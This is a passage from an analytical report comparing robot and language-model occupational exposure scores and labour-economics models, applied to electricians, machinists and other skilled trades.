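The second step is the core of the score:

raw ROE = Σ (R × importance × level) ÷ Σ (importance × level)

The ranking of occupations hardly depends on which model does the rating. When Sartor and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen3-14B, the values for individual pairs changed noticeably, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets, but the occupation scores correlated at 0.98. Seven people who rated 50 of the pairs put them in much the same order as GPT-OSS-20B but rated 82% of them higher, which is another reason to use ROE only as a ranking.

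One reason for this stability is that the order of the occupations mostly reflects how physical each job is according to O\*NET. Another check replaced all the ratings with a value of one for the 19 abilities classed in O\*NET as physical or psychomotor (to do with controlled movement) and zero for everything else. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full scores, so the 78 documents and 16,640 ratings add rather little to the order.

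### Where trades and operators stand

Sartor and colleagues list only the highest- and lowest-ranked occupations, and electricians, machinists and industrial repairers are in neither group. Their job families all have high averages, though. The table gives each family's average ROE and average score on the language-model version of AIOE, in standard deviations from the mean. The example occupations were added for this report to show the kind of work in each family.

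| Job family | Examples | ROE | AIOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | Electricians, pile-driver operators | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | Truck drivers, dredge operators | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | Machinists, sewing-machine operators | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | Industrial repairers | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Office and administrative support | Secretaries | −0.69 | 0.69 |
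| Computer and mathematical | Programmers | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | Lawyers | −1.43 | 1.39 |

The two scores rank the 22 job families in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Construction and extraction is the most exposed to robotics and the least exposed to language models.

This opposition comes partly from the method. ROE and AIOE both average over the same 52 abilities, and each ability takes up a share of the job. Written expression has the lowest robot relatedness, at 0.31, and is about as close to a language model's work as an ability can be, so jobs that involve more writing tend to score higher on AIOE and lower on ROE. But the method does not explain the whole pattern. Sartor and colleagues also draw on a study by Mertens and colleagues in which experienced workers judged the output of language models on O\*NET tasks. By that measure, models released between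 2023 and 2025 could complete 12% of the tasks in construction and extraction without human edits, compared with 52% in computer and mathematical jobs.

The family averages are of little use for comparing skilled trades with machine operation, because each family includes both. Electricians are in the same family as pile-driver operators, and machinists are in the same family as sewing machine operators. The average for production differs from the average for installation and repair by only 0.06, which is too small to say that repair is safer.

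The industry version of the score is easy to misread in a similar way. "Other specialty trade contractors" rank 14th of 250 industries, but in the official classification that group covers work such as site preparation. Electrical and plumbing contractors belong to a different group, so the ranking is not a finding about electricians.

The ability values partly explain an electrician's score. Of the four abilities rated highest in the electricians' careers-site profile, near vision has a robot relatedness of 4.14, about the average for the 52 abilities. Deductive reasoning has a value of 5.75 and inductive reasoning 5.16. Problem sensitivity, the ability to notice that something is wrong, has a value of 7.80, higher than manual dexterity. It therefore raises the trade's exposure to robots, which is surprising if one expects fault-finding to protect the trade. This happens because the list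 of things robots are supposed to do includes perception, self-monitoring and reasoning.

### What the formula leaves out

ROE has no term for difficulty. The researchers told the rating model to assume that the robot has the capability and to ignore whether present machines can match a human, which is one reason they call the score an upper bound. A job can therefore rank near the top because most of its abilities are physical or spatial. Hand sewers rank third of the 774 occupations, even though limp cloth is among the harder things for a robot to handle. Airline pilots rank 14th, largely because spatial orientation has the highest relatedness of any ability, at 11.75.

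The weighting can even reverse the effect of difficulty, making a job that needs exceptionally skilled hands look more exposed than one that needs ordinary hands. For example, two jobs might use only manual dexterity (R = 7.00) and oral expression (R = 1.54), with both abilities equally important. A job that needs both at the same level has a raw score of 4.27, but the score rises to 5.18 if the job needs twice the level of dexterity. Dentists and oral surgeons, who score high on ROE, are probably examples of this effect.

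Adding up the capabilities is also a problem for the skilled trades, because a single task can require several at once. Replacing a breaker in a crowded panel, for example, takes sight, touch, reach and a correct idea of what each wire does. A robot that lacks one of these can't do the job, but the others still count in full toward the sum. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that they treat capabilities as separable, and that the index cannot represent a task that needs several together.

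The researchers removed one capability at a time and recalculated the ranking. Of the 16 capabilities, physical collaboration had the largest effect, moving the average occupation by 2.5 percentile points. The sense of touch and force had the smallest, at 0.4 points, yet a robot that can't feel resistance would have trouble tightening a terminal or freeing a seized bolt. When the researchers removed all four manipulation capabilities together, leaving a robot that couldn't grip anything or use a tool, the average occupation moved 11.6 points. Even then, 64% of the most exposed tenth of occupations stayed in the top tenth.

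### Why pile drivers come first and last

Pile-driver operators are last and dredge operators next to last in the patent ranking by Septiandri and colleagues, but on ROE they are first and twelfth. These differences don't seem to be due to a mistake by either team.

Pile driver operators score high on ROE because of the physical and sensory abilities their job uses. Lining up a hammer with a pile from a cab presumably takes depth perception (robot relatedness 8.35), control precision (7.39) and the ability to time a movement against something else that is moving (6.74), all well above the average of 4.2. The job needs little of the writing or speaking that would lower the score. ROE doesn't depend on what the machine is for, so driving piles, dredging a harbour and felling trees with a harvester all score high. The patent measure does depend on the machine's purpose, and few AI patents seem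 to have concerned piles or dredging.

Scores based on patents can agree with scores based on abilities. Sartor and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.79, across 332 occupations, between ROE and Webb's score based on industrial-robot patents. The conflict over pile drivers is probably due more to the choice of AI patents than to the use of patents in general.

The two rankings also agree on industrial truck and tractor operators, a large group who mostly drive forklifts. They are sixth on ROE and tenth in the AI patent ranking. Since the methods have so little in common, this agreement is more informative than either rank alone. Neither ranking shows whether a pile-driving rig could work without an operator, because that depends on what actual machines can do.

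### Rating robots that already exist

*What work can robots do?*, by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, presents a task-based index that covers only what actual robots have demonstrated so far. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the paper in September 2026. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts.

They worked through about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. For each physical task, the question was how demanding a setting a robot could handle:

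- a space designed for robots, such as a factory assembly line
- a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse
- a changing and unpredictable environment, such as a public road

The occupation score runs from 0 to 3, which presumably corresponds to these settings, and weights each task by the time it takes. Accounting for setting is an advantage over ROE for judging manual work. A robot that can weld only inside a fenced cell counts for less than one that could weld on a building site, and much of the difference between a machine operator's job and an electrician's is the setting.

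Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time in the United States, and robots can do 74% of that under some conditions, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Multiplying the two gives the study's main figure, 34% of working hours. But Anthropic adds that robots can do this work "mostly in limited settings", so the 34% includes much work that a robot could do only if an employer rebuilt the workplace around it.

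Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed. Robots can do 97% of packers' tasks, but present robots can do little general repair work, even in highly controlled environments. Anthropic doesn't single out electricians or plumbers in its key findings, but much of their work is closer to general repair than to packing boxes, so they probably rank below the warehouse jobs.

In the same study, about 80% of working time is exposed to robots or language models. The rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Physical work that robots can't do in any setting is 12% of all working time (46% minus 34%). If language models can't do it either, it makes up more than half of the unexposed 20%. Repair work is presumably a good part of this physical work.

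These figures also have weaknesses. 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese commentary, points out that Claude did the ratings, that it sometimes inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar work, and that 34% is not the share of jobs that robots will replace. The inference is the main concern, because Epoch AI reports that most demonstrations show robots tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and advises against assuming that a skill transfers. If Claude overrated the robots, the true figure for physical work is lower than 74%, and the low rating for general repair is more convincing, because it was low despite the overrating.

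### How the ranking changes

Scoring occupations by demonstrated ability instead of relatedness produces a fairly similar ranking. Sartor and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two scores across all 774 occupations, and 0.87 across the 22 job families. Both scores are high for physical work and low for desk work.

Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists are among the exceptions, with high scores on ROE and scores close to zero on the Anthropic index. Robots are in principle related to precise manual work, but no robot has been shown to be able to do these jobs. Bank tellers and casino cashiers differ in the opposite direction, probably because machines that count and dispense cash have existed for decades. An "upper bound" based on relatedness can therefore miss automation that has already happened.

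The scores seem to disagree about repair, as they do about dentistry. The installation and repair family has the fifth-highest average on ROE, 0.92 standard deviations above the mean, but general repair is one of Anthropic's two examples of work that robots mostly can't do. Forklift drivers and packers rank high on both scores, which means that their work resembles what robots are for and that robots have done much of it somewhere. For repairers, the high ROE rank is evidence only of the resemblance.

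A person choosing a trade for the next few years would learn more from the Anthropic index. For a whole career, it is harder to choose between that index and ROE. Sartor and colleagues built ROE for the case where robots learn to generalise across tasks and environments, and if that happens quickly, today's demonstrations will be a poor guide. Anthropic finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that pace, half of what they can't do today would still be out of reach in about 35 years. A breakthrough in general-purpose robots would break the trend, and the trend can't be used to predict one.

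### Able to do the work, and cheap enough

Anthropic also estimated the yearly cost of using robots to do the same amount of work as a person. The total includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Robots are estimated to be cheaper for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Welding shows why the gap is so wide. 최 reports that robots with cameras and AI can make the weld. But a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. A list of capabilities or a video of a robot welding would leave out this other work, which is what makes the trade expensive to automate. Packing involves much less of it and is among the occupations where robots can already compete on cost.

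Falling robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share only slowly. A 20% price drop would bring it to just 0.8% of working time. If prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, the share would take 40 years to reach 10%, and a robot would then cost roughly 30% of today's price. 中村 notes that these calculations hold wages and job content fixed, and that the study also models faster progress. The 40-year figure is best read as a projection of past trends in robotics.

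Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs with high scores than in others, which is some evidence that the index captures more than technical possibility. This is weaker support for the ranking than it first appears, because an index of what robots can do today will give high scores to jobs that decades of automation have already changed. Part of the relationship therefore exists because past automation raised the present scores.

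## Scores from language-model ratings and usage records

Manual jobs rank near the top in robot exposure scores because robots can move things, but near the bottom in language-model scores because a language model is only software. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports an average language-model exposure of 0.069 for construction and extraction occupations and 0.217 for transportation and material moving, compared with 0.741 for computer and mathematical occupations.

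The labels of manual tasks have changed little in three years of AI progress. The 2026 rubric by Mouchel and colleagues assumes a more capable assistant, but one that still has no physical sensors or moving parts. Its examples of E0 include operating machinery and any inspection or repair that requires touch or specialised instruments.

### The exposed parts of a trade

Skilled trades also involve reading, writing and looking things up. Applied to a repair trade, the 2026 definitions would give roughly these classes:

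| Part of the job | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates, invoices and job records | E1 | Drafting and form-filling in ordinary office software |
| Looking up a code rule or a page in a manual | E1 | Answering questions from documents |
| Reading a scanned wiring diagram | E3 | Needs a system that can interpret images |
| Diagnosing a fault from a plant's maintenance logs | E2 | Needs access to the company's internal systems |
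| Opening the machine, measuring and replacing the part | E0 | Needs hands and instruments |

O\*NET's task statements don't always separate diagnosis from repair. If one statement covers both, ten minutes saved on the manual may not affect the score.

Mouchel and colleagues found many such cases. Of 1,288 tasks with measurable use of Claude, 304 (24%) score E0 on one version of their index. Most of these involve some drafting or documentation, but other work takes up most of the time. A low score for a trade therefore means that AI can't halve the time for most of its tasks, but tradespeople may still find plenty of uses for it.

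### How well models do the written work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge language models' output. They first used GPT-4 to screen O\*NET's tasks and kept those where a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%. For each remaining task, they generated realistic examples of about 150 words, which had to contain all the information needed for an answer. The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

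People with at least six months of experience in the occupation then rated five answers to each example. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The workers accepted 60% of all answers, and the rate was higher in the manual job families. It was 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest of all 22 families, and 55.6% in computer and mathematical work.

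This changes how to read the 12% figure for construction tasks that Sartor and colleagues cite from the study. The figure matches the share of tasks that passed the screen multiplied by the share of answers that workers accepted. The table repeats the calculation for other families, using screening shares from the March 2026 version by Mertens and colleagues and acceptance rates from the July version.

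| Job family | Tasks passing the screen | Answers accepted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Production | 26% | 67.9% | 18% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

The gap between construction and computer work comes entirely from the first column. Few construction tasks involve much text, but for those that do, the models' answers were acceptable slightly more often than for computing tasks.

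The share of tasks that AI can complete is probably even lower than 12%. Most tasks that passed the screen are only partly text-based, and the models did only the written part. The examples also gave the models all the information they needed, whereas an electrician on a site often spends most of the time gathering it.

The acceptance rates are less certain for manual work. The construction figure is based on 665 ratings, or about 130 examples. Workers in some trades may also judge text more leniently than lawyers, who accepted the fewest answers. Current models would probably do better than those in the study, because the newest ones tested are from August 2025 and the success rate of the best models was rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

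### Observed exposure

Feasibility ratings don't show whether anyone uses AI for a task. In March 2026 Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a score, called observed exposure, that combines such ratings with records of use. They match work-related use of Claude to O\*NET tasks, counting both chats and requests that other software sends to the model. In the notation of Mouchel and colleagues, the value of a task is a product of three terms:

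task value = U × F × A

- **U (use)** is 1 if the task has at least 100 matching records, about 0.0025% of the traffic, and 0 otherwise.
- **F (feasibility)** is 1 if the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues give the task at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- **A (automation)** runs from 0.5, if people use Claude only for help, to 1, if they hand the task over.

An occupation's score is the average of its task values, weighted by the time each task takes.

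The invented electrician from the first section illustrates this. Suppose people use Claude for two of the job's tasks, estimates and paperwork (10% of the time) and fault-finding (25%), and always as a helper. The score is then 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.175. If the 2023 raters had labeled fault-finding E0, the score would be 0.05, however often people used Claude for it.

The feasibility term is a serious limitation for manual trades. About 3% of recorded Claude use is for tasks rated infeasible (E0) in 2023, and the formula sets all of it to zero. This excludes little use across the whole economy, but if nearly every task in a trade is rated E0, most of the trade's AI use could fall within that 3%.

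Because of the same term, the score can't independently confirm the 2023 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this objection to a score that combines feasibility ratings with platform activity, and concludes that the combined score can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

Anthropic's main result is that people use language models for far fewer tasks than seem feasible. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use of Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%.

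At the other end, 30% of US workers are in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched have a value above zero. A zero can mean that AI is useless for the task, that few people have tried using it, or that people use a different AI product.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared the score with Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment projections, which show 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034 for every 10 percentage points of extra coverage. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. The correlation with coverage is weak support for the score because it shows only agreement with another forecast, and they note that government projections have historically improved little on simply extending past trends.

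The study found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers since late 2022. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations fell by 14% relative to 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. The baseline for these comparisons is workers with zero coverage, including many manual and service workers. The study can therefore show whether programmers have fared worse than motorcycle mechanics, but it can't detect an effect of AI on the mechanics.

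### Microsoft's measure

Microsoft researchers led by Kiran Tomlinson built a score from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. *Working with AI* (2025) replaces O\*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks with 332 broader work activities that recur across occupations. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the score reflects how often the AI succeeded and requires that it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. A later version also uses a classification of tasks as physical or non-physical.

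This method doesn't filter tasks by the 2023 ratings, so Copilot use can count even for tasks rated as having no potential. But use in one occupation can also raise the scores of others that share the same activities. If office managers often ask Copilot how to estimate project costs, scores can rise for every occupation that includes cost estimation, including trades whose members have never used Copilot. The distinction between physical and non-physical tasks presumably limits this problem for hands-on work, but not for the paperwork that trades share with offices.

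### Whose conversations the scores count

Scores based on usage also depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure this with a simple ratio:

ψ = an occupation's share of conversations ÷ its share of employment

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of US employment, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of 0.08. Construction, production and transportation also have smaller shares of conversations than of employment.

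Scores based on usage records shift as the mix of users changes. Between Anthropic's first and fifth data releases, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut think that new products such as Claude Code, which brought in more programmers, explain these moves better than improvements in the model do.

They also recalculated the scores as if each occupation used the platform in proportion to its size. The top of the ranking then shifts from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The link between Anthropic's score and projected job growth shrinks by 45%. Manual tasks rated E0, however, still count as zero after the reweighting.

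Tradespeople's use of AI can also be counted under the wrong occupation. Yin and Ogut cite a study in which more than 15% of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot matched the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations with that task. If a plumber asks a chatbot to tidy up a quote for a customer, the conversation may well be matched to that task and would then add to editors' exposure scores.

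National surveys avoid these problems by asking workers directly whether they use AI. But Yin and Ogut point out that each round is often too small to give a reliable rate for a single detailed occupation. A survey that can report on construction workers as a group may still include too few electricians or industrial repairers to give a reliable rate for either trade. Usage scores and worker surveys also differ on where AI is used, with a correlation of at most 0.41 for every platform score that Yin and Ogut tested.

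### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 BLS published a table that rates the AI exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. The table combines five sources. The three theoretical sources are AIOE, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and similar ratings by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two are Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's measure.

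BLS built the categories in four steps:

1. For each source, it converted every occupation's score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score.
2. It estimated 211 missing ranks, affecting 75 occupations, from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.
3. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage-based ranks.
4. It used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations into four groups based on these two numbers.

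The tasks of an occupation in the low category generally don't match what AI models can do, and the usage records show AI doing few of them. Electricians, machinists and industrial repairers probably belong in one of the two lower categories, since the sources generally give manual work low scores. The placement of machinists is the least certain, because programming a machine tool is partly desk work.

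The five sources overlap, because three of them depend on the same 2023 rubric. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied that rubric with a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's score uses the 2023 ratings as a filter. The rubric also strongly influences the theoretical median, because if two of the three ranks agree, the median equals their shared value regardless of the third.

Percentile ranks can also exaggerate small differences among manual jobs. Suppose that 250 of 800 occupations have no observed exposure. All 250 get a rank of 0, but an occupation with the smallest positive score gets a rank of 0.31. A trade could make that jump because one paperwork task went from 99 to 100 records. The jump wouldn't mean much, though it might not change the final category, since BLS also uses Microsoft's measure and the theoretical ranks.

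The five theoretical sources are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and most leave out image and video generation. So they probably understate how exposed a trade's paperwork and code look-up are now.

BLS states that the categories compare occupations with each other and are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity. They don't estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it, and they don't separate automation from augmentation. BLS warns that an occupation in the low category is not necessarily safe from future technology.

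### When language models do the rating

Many of these scores depend on a language model's ratings of what language models can do. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. This is the replication Lund and colleagues describe, with the 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure. The three newer models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the white-collar example of accountants, whom Claude rated as highly exposed and Gemini rated much lower.

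The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on jobs. Counties with more exposed workers had significantly lower employment when one model's ratings were used, but the estimate was positive and not statistically significant with another's. Yin describes the positive estimate more strongly in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), writing that exposure under that model "predicted employment gains", but an insignificant estimate is also compatible with no effect.

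The models disagreed most about supervisory and mixed jobs, so the score for a construction foreman or for an industrial repairer who also programs control systems is less reliable than the score for a labourer.

A different rubric may reduce the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three newer models to rate nearly 18,000 tasks, with a rubric that first separates out physical work. The average occupation scored 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 with the three models. These scores correlated with the 2023 ratings at about 0.91, but at around 0.4 among tasks that weren't screened out as physical. Most of the agreement between old and new scores therefore comes from recognising which tasks are physical.

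The 2023 ratings are also a poor guide to actual use among the tasks rated feasible. Mouchel and colleagues paired tasks that people use Claude for with tasks they don't, and measured how often the first had the higher rating, counting ties as half. The 2023 ratings scored 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Mouchel and colleagues' own ratings scored 64% to 67%.

A version of the newer index fitted to Claude use counts more exposed US workers than the 2023 ratings do at δ = 0 (8.6 million against 5.5 million), but fewer at δ = 1 (45.0 million against 74.1 million).

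Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, asks whether the leading scores reflect much about AI. Across 773 occupations, AIOE correlates at 0.85 with an index of the cognitive abilities a job needs and at −0.91 with an index of manual abilities. For the GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the figures are 0.70 and −0.83. A single factor also accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AI applications behind AIOE, so distinguishing image applications from text applications makes little difference to the ranking.

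Language models do cognitive work, so a good score for them should arguably follow cognitive content. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't help researchers separate the effect of AI from other trends affecting office jobs. For instance, jobs with higher scores pay more, but Rai finds that this relationship reverses after controlling for cognitive content.

The correlation of −0.91 means that a trade's low AIOE rank adds little information once we know the job is manual. Webb's patent-based score is almost uncorrelated with both AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings, though Rai notes that nobody has yet established what it measures.

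### Complementarity in the building trades

Some analysts pair the exposure score with a complementarity score, which estimates whether AI would work alongside people in an occupation or instead of them. Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* applies both scores to 148 occupations in construction, design and engineering, with 17.3 million US workers. It uses AIOE for exposure and theta, an index by Pizzinelli and colleagues, for complementarity. Occupations with a theta above the average of 0.5725 count as more complementary.

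By these measures, 83.6% of the workers, including 772,000 electricians, are in occupations with below-average exposure, and 73.8% are in occupations with above-average complementarity. The second group includes electricians, pipelayers, and heating and cooling mechanics, but not tile setters, drywall tapers or machine feeders. Complementarity therefore differs among manual occupations that AIOE alone would mostly place together at the low end.

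Brookings concludes that most of these workers who use AI will find that it complements their labour. This is too confident, because theta is a score for the whole occupation and doesn't measure what happens when someone uses a particular tool. Theta also matters less when exposure is low. An electrician's high theta suggests that AI would help with the part of the job it can affect, but language models can affect only a small part.

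The wage comparison has a similar weakness, because it compares the pay of occupations with different scores, and the scores don't measure whether workers use AI. Median pay is $69,491 in the more complementary occupations and $52,400 in the others, and Brookings writes that familiarity with AI and its use tend to result in higher wages. But the better-paid group includes civil engineers, architects and many managers, whose pay was higher long before chatbots were available.

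Brookings adds that AI in robots and industrial tools will almost certainly make inroads into building and production work. Neither of its two scores covers that possibility, so "durability" in the title applies at most to AI used through a screen.

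## Economic theory: from exposed tasks to numbers employed

A tool can complement electricians' work and still leave contractors employing fewer electricians. If it saves each electrician an hour a day, the same crew can finish more work, and the size of the crew then depends on whether customers order more. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cautions that its index doesn't predict net employment, partly because employment also depends on how much demand for the remaining work rises when output becomes cheaper. Economists have studied for decades how changes in tasks affect the number of jobs, mostly with machines other than AI in mind.

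### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use what has become the standard model. Producing anything takes a set of tasks, and a firm gives each task to workers or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the condition for using a machine as a comparison of output per dollar:

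machine's hourly output ÷ its hourly cost ≥ worker's hourly output ÷ hourly wage

A robot that welds half as fast as a person therefore gets the work if it costs less than half as much per hour. Automation then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks, so the firm needs less labour for each unit it makes.
- **Productivity:** production gets cheaper, customers buy more, and the firm needs more labour for the tasks that people still do.
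- **New tasks:** technology creates work that didn't exist before and that people do better than machines, such as servicing the new robots.

Displacement lowers the demand for labour, while higher productivity and new tasks raise it, so employment can rise or fall in the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to separate the effects. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

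An exposure score measures displacement at most. It leaves out the productivity effect, which can be small even when displacement is large. Jones and Tonetti prove that if a firm replaces a worker with a machine at the exact point where the two cost the same, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gains come later, because machines tend to improve faster than people. The first robots to pack more cheaply than workers could therefore displace many packers while barely lowering the price of packing.

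### Demand and the invented electrician

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more workers. Later, as output per worker kept rising, employment fell. The industry that wove broad cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade explains some of that fall. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, finds a similar rise and fall in employment in steel and car making.

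Bessen argues that the difference lay in the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. When cloth was expensive, most people could afford little of it, and each price cut brought new buyers and new uses such as curtains. Once households had most of the cloth they wanted, further cuts sold little more. In his model, competition sets the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, which leads to a simple rule for small changes:

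% change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × % rise in output per worker

Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. This threshold assumes that wages are the only cost. Most trades have other costs, so the elasticity must be higher than 1 to keep employment from falling.

If AI halves the time the invented electrician spends on plan reading and paperwork, which fill 20% of working hours, each electrical job needs 10% fewer hours. If labour makes up 60% of the price and the rest pays for materials, vans and overheads, the price falls by 6%. The table multiplies the hours still needed per job (0.90) by the growth in the number of jobs.

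| Case | Jobs ordered | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5 | +3% | 0.90 × 1.03 = 0.927, a fall of 7.3% |
| Elasticity 2 | +12% | 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008, a rise of 0.8% |
| Elasticity 0.5, plus 10% more demand from outside | +13.3% | 0.90 × 1.03 × 1.10 = 1.020, a rise of 2.0% |
| Elasticity 2, but contractors pass on only half the saving | +6% | 0.90 × 1.06 = 0.954, a fall of 4.6% |

To keep employment level, orders have to grow by about 11%, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.85. If contractors keep half of the saving, the price falls by only 3% and the required elasticity doubles to 3.7.

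In the third case, the extra demand has a cause unrelated to the tool, such as a boom in data-centre construction. The number of electricians grows by 2% but is still about 7% lower than it would be without the tool. Someone who looked only at the growth might conclude that the tool had eliminated no jobs.

The calculations also assume that every electrician uses the tool, that it costs nothing, that wages and working hours stay the same, and that contractors cut paid hours by the full amount of time saved. If electricians spend some of that time on longer breaks or more careful testing, contractors have smaller savings to pass on to customers and less reason to cut staff.

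An elasticity of 1.85 seems high for electrical work. A family whose lights have failed will pay almost any price to fix them, and wiring is a small part of the cost of a new house, so a 6% cut in the electrician's bill won't lead to many extra houses. Demand for optional work, such as garden lighting or a car charger, probably responds more. A contractor who cuts prices can win customers from rivals, but that adds no work for the trade as a whole. A labour-saving tool would therefore probably reduce the number of electricians slightly unless demand grew for other reasons. Machinists may face more elastic demand, because a shop can ship its parts anywhere and cheaper domestic parts can replace imports.

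### When every task has to be done

These calculations add up time savings task by task, as the exposure scores do. But tasks often depend on each other. A rewired house is of little use until someone connects it to the supply, even if the estimate and invoice are ready sooner.

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model, doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another, and a parameter σ (sigma) measures how far it does. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to:

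1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ amount of task A + 1 ÷ amount of task B

If the amounts of tasks A and B are both 1, output is 0.5. If AI makes task A ten times as plentiful, output rises to 0.91, and another tenfold increase brings it only to 0.99. Output can never exceed 1, the amount of task B. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the US economy, which makes output level off even sooner. They support a low value with the history of computing. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, because computing became so cheap.

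Even if software did the electrician's plan reading and paperwork instantly, 80% of the work hours would remain, so the electrician could finish at most 25% more jobs in the same time.

Bottlenecks can also benefit the people who work at them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which task qualities multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the whole. If a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, and pay can rise. They conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, because the scores add up the tasks. The argument depends on extra time improving the remaining work. Extra time may well improve the testing of a complicated installation, but not the mounting of a switch box that is already firmly on the wall.

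The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, do it with AI and check the result, or leave several consecutive steps to AI and check only the last. A longer chain needs no extra checks, so when AI already does the neighbouring steps, a firm may also give it a step that a person would do better.

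Each additional step also adds a chance of failure. A chain of five steps succeeds 59% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 98% reliable. Better AI may therefore change little for years and then suddenly make a long chain worthwhile.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model against records of how people use Claude. They had a language model put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in order, and also used business processes that practitioners had documented step by step. AI did neighbouring steps together far more often than expected by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer steps in those where the exposed steps were more scattered.

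Preparing an electrician's estimate seems suited to a chain of AI steps, because reading the plans, counting the fittings, looking up prices and drafting the quote happen in sequence on a screen. In fault-finding, the electrician alternates between thinking and measuring, and every reading from a hand-held meter breaks the chain. A score that counts exposed steps would not reflect this difference.

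*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds that higher average exposure lowers demand for an occupation within firms, but that the loss is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their time to the others. Language models mostly affect a few desk tasks in an electrician's job, so by this reasoning they should eliminate fewer jobs than they would if the same average exposure were spread across the whole working day.

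### Easy tasks, hard tasks and who can enter

Which tasks a job loses can matter as much as how many. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two office jobs that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly easier work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

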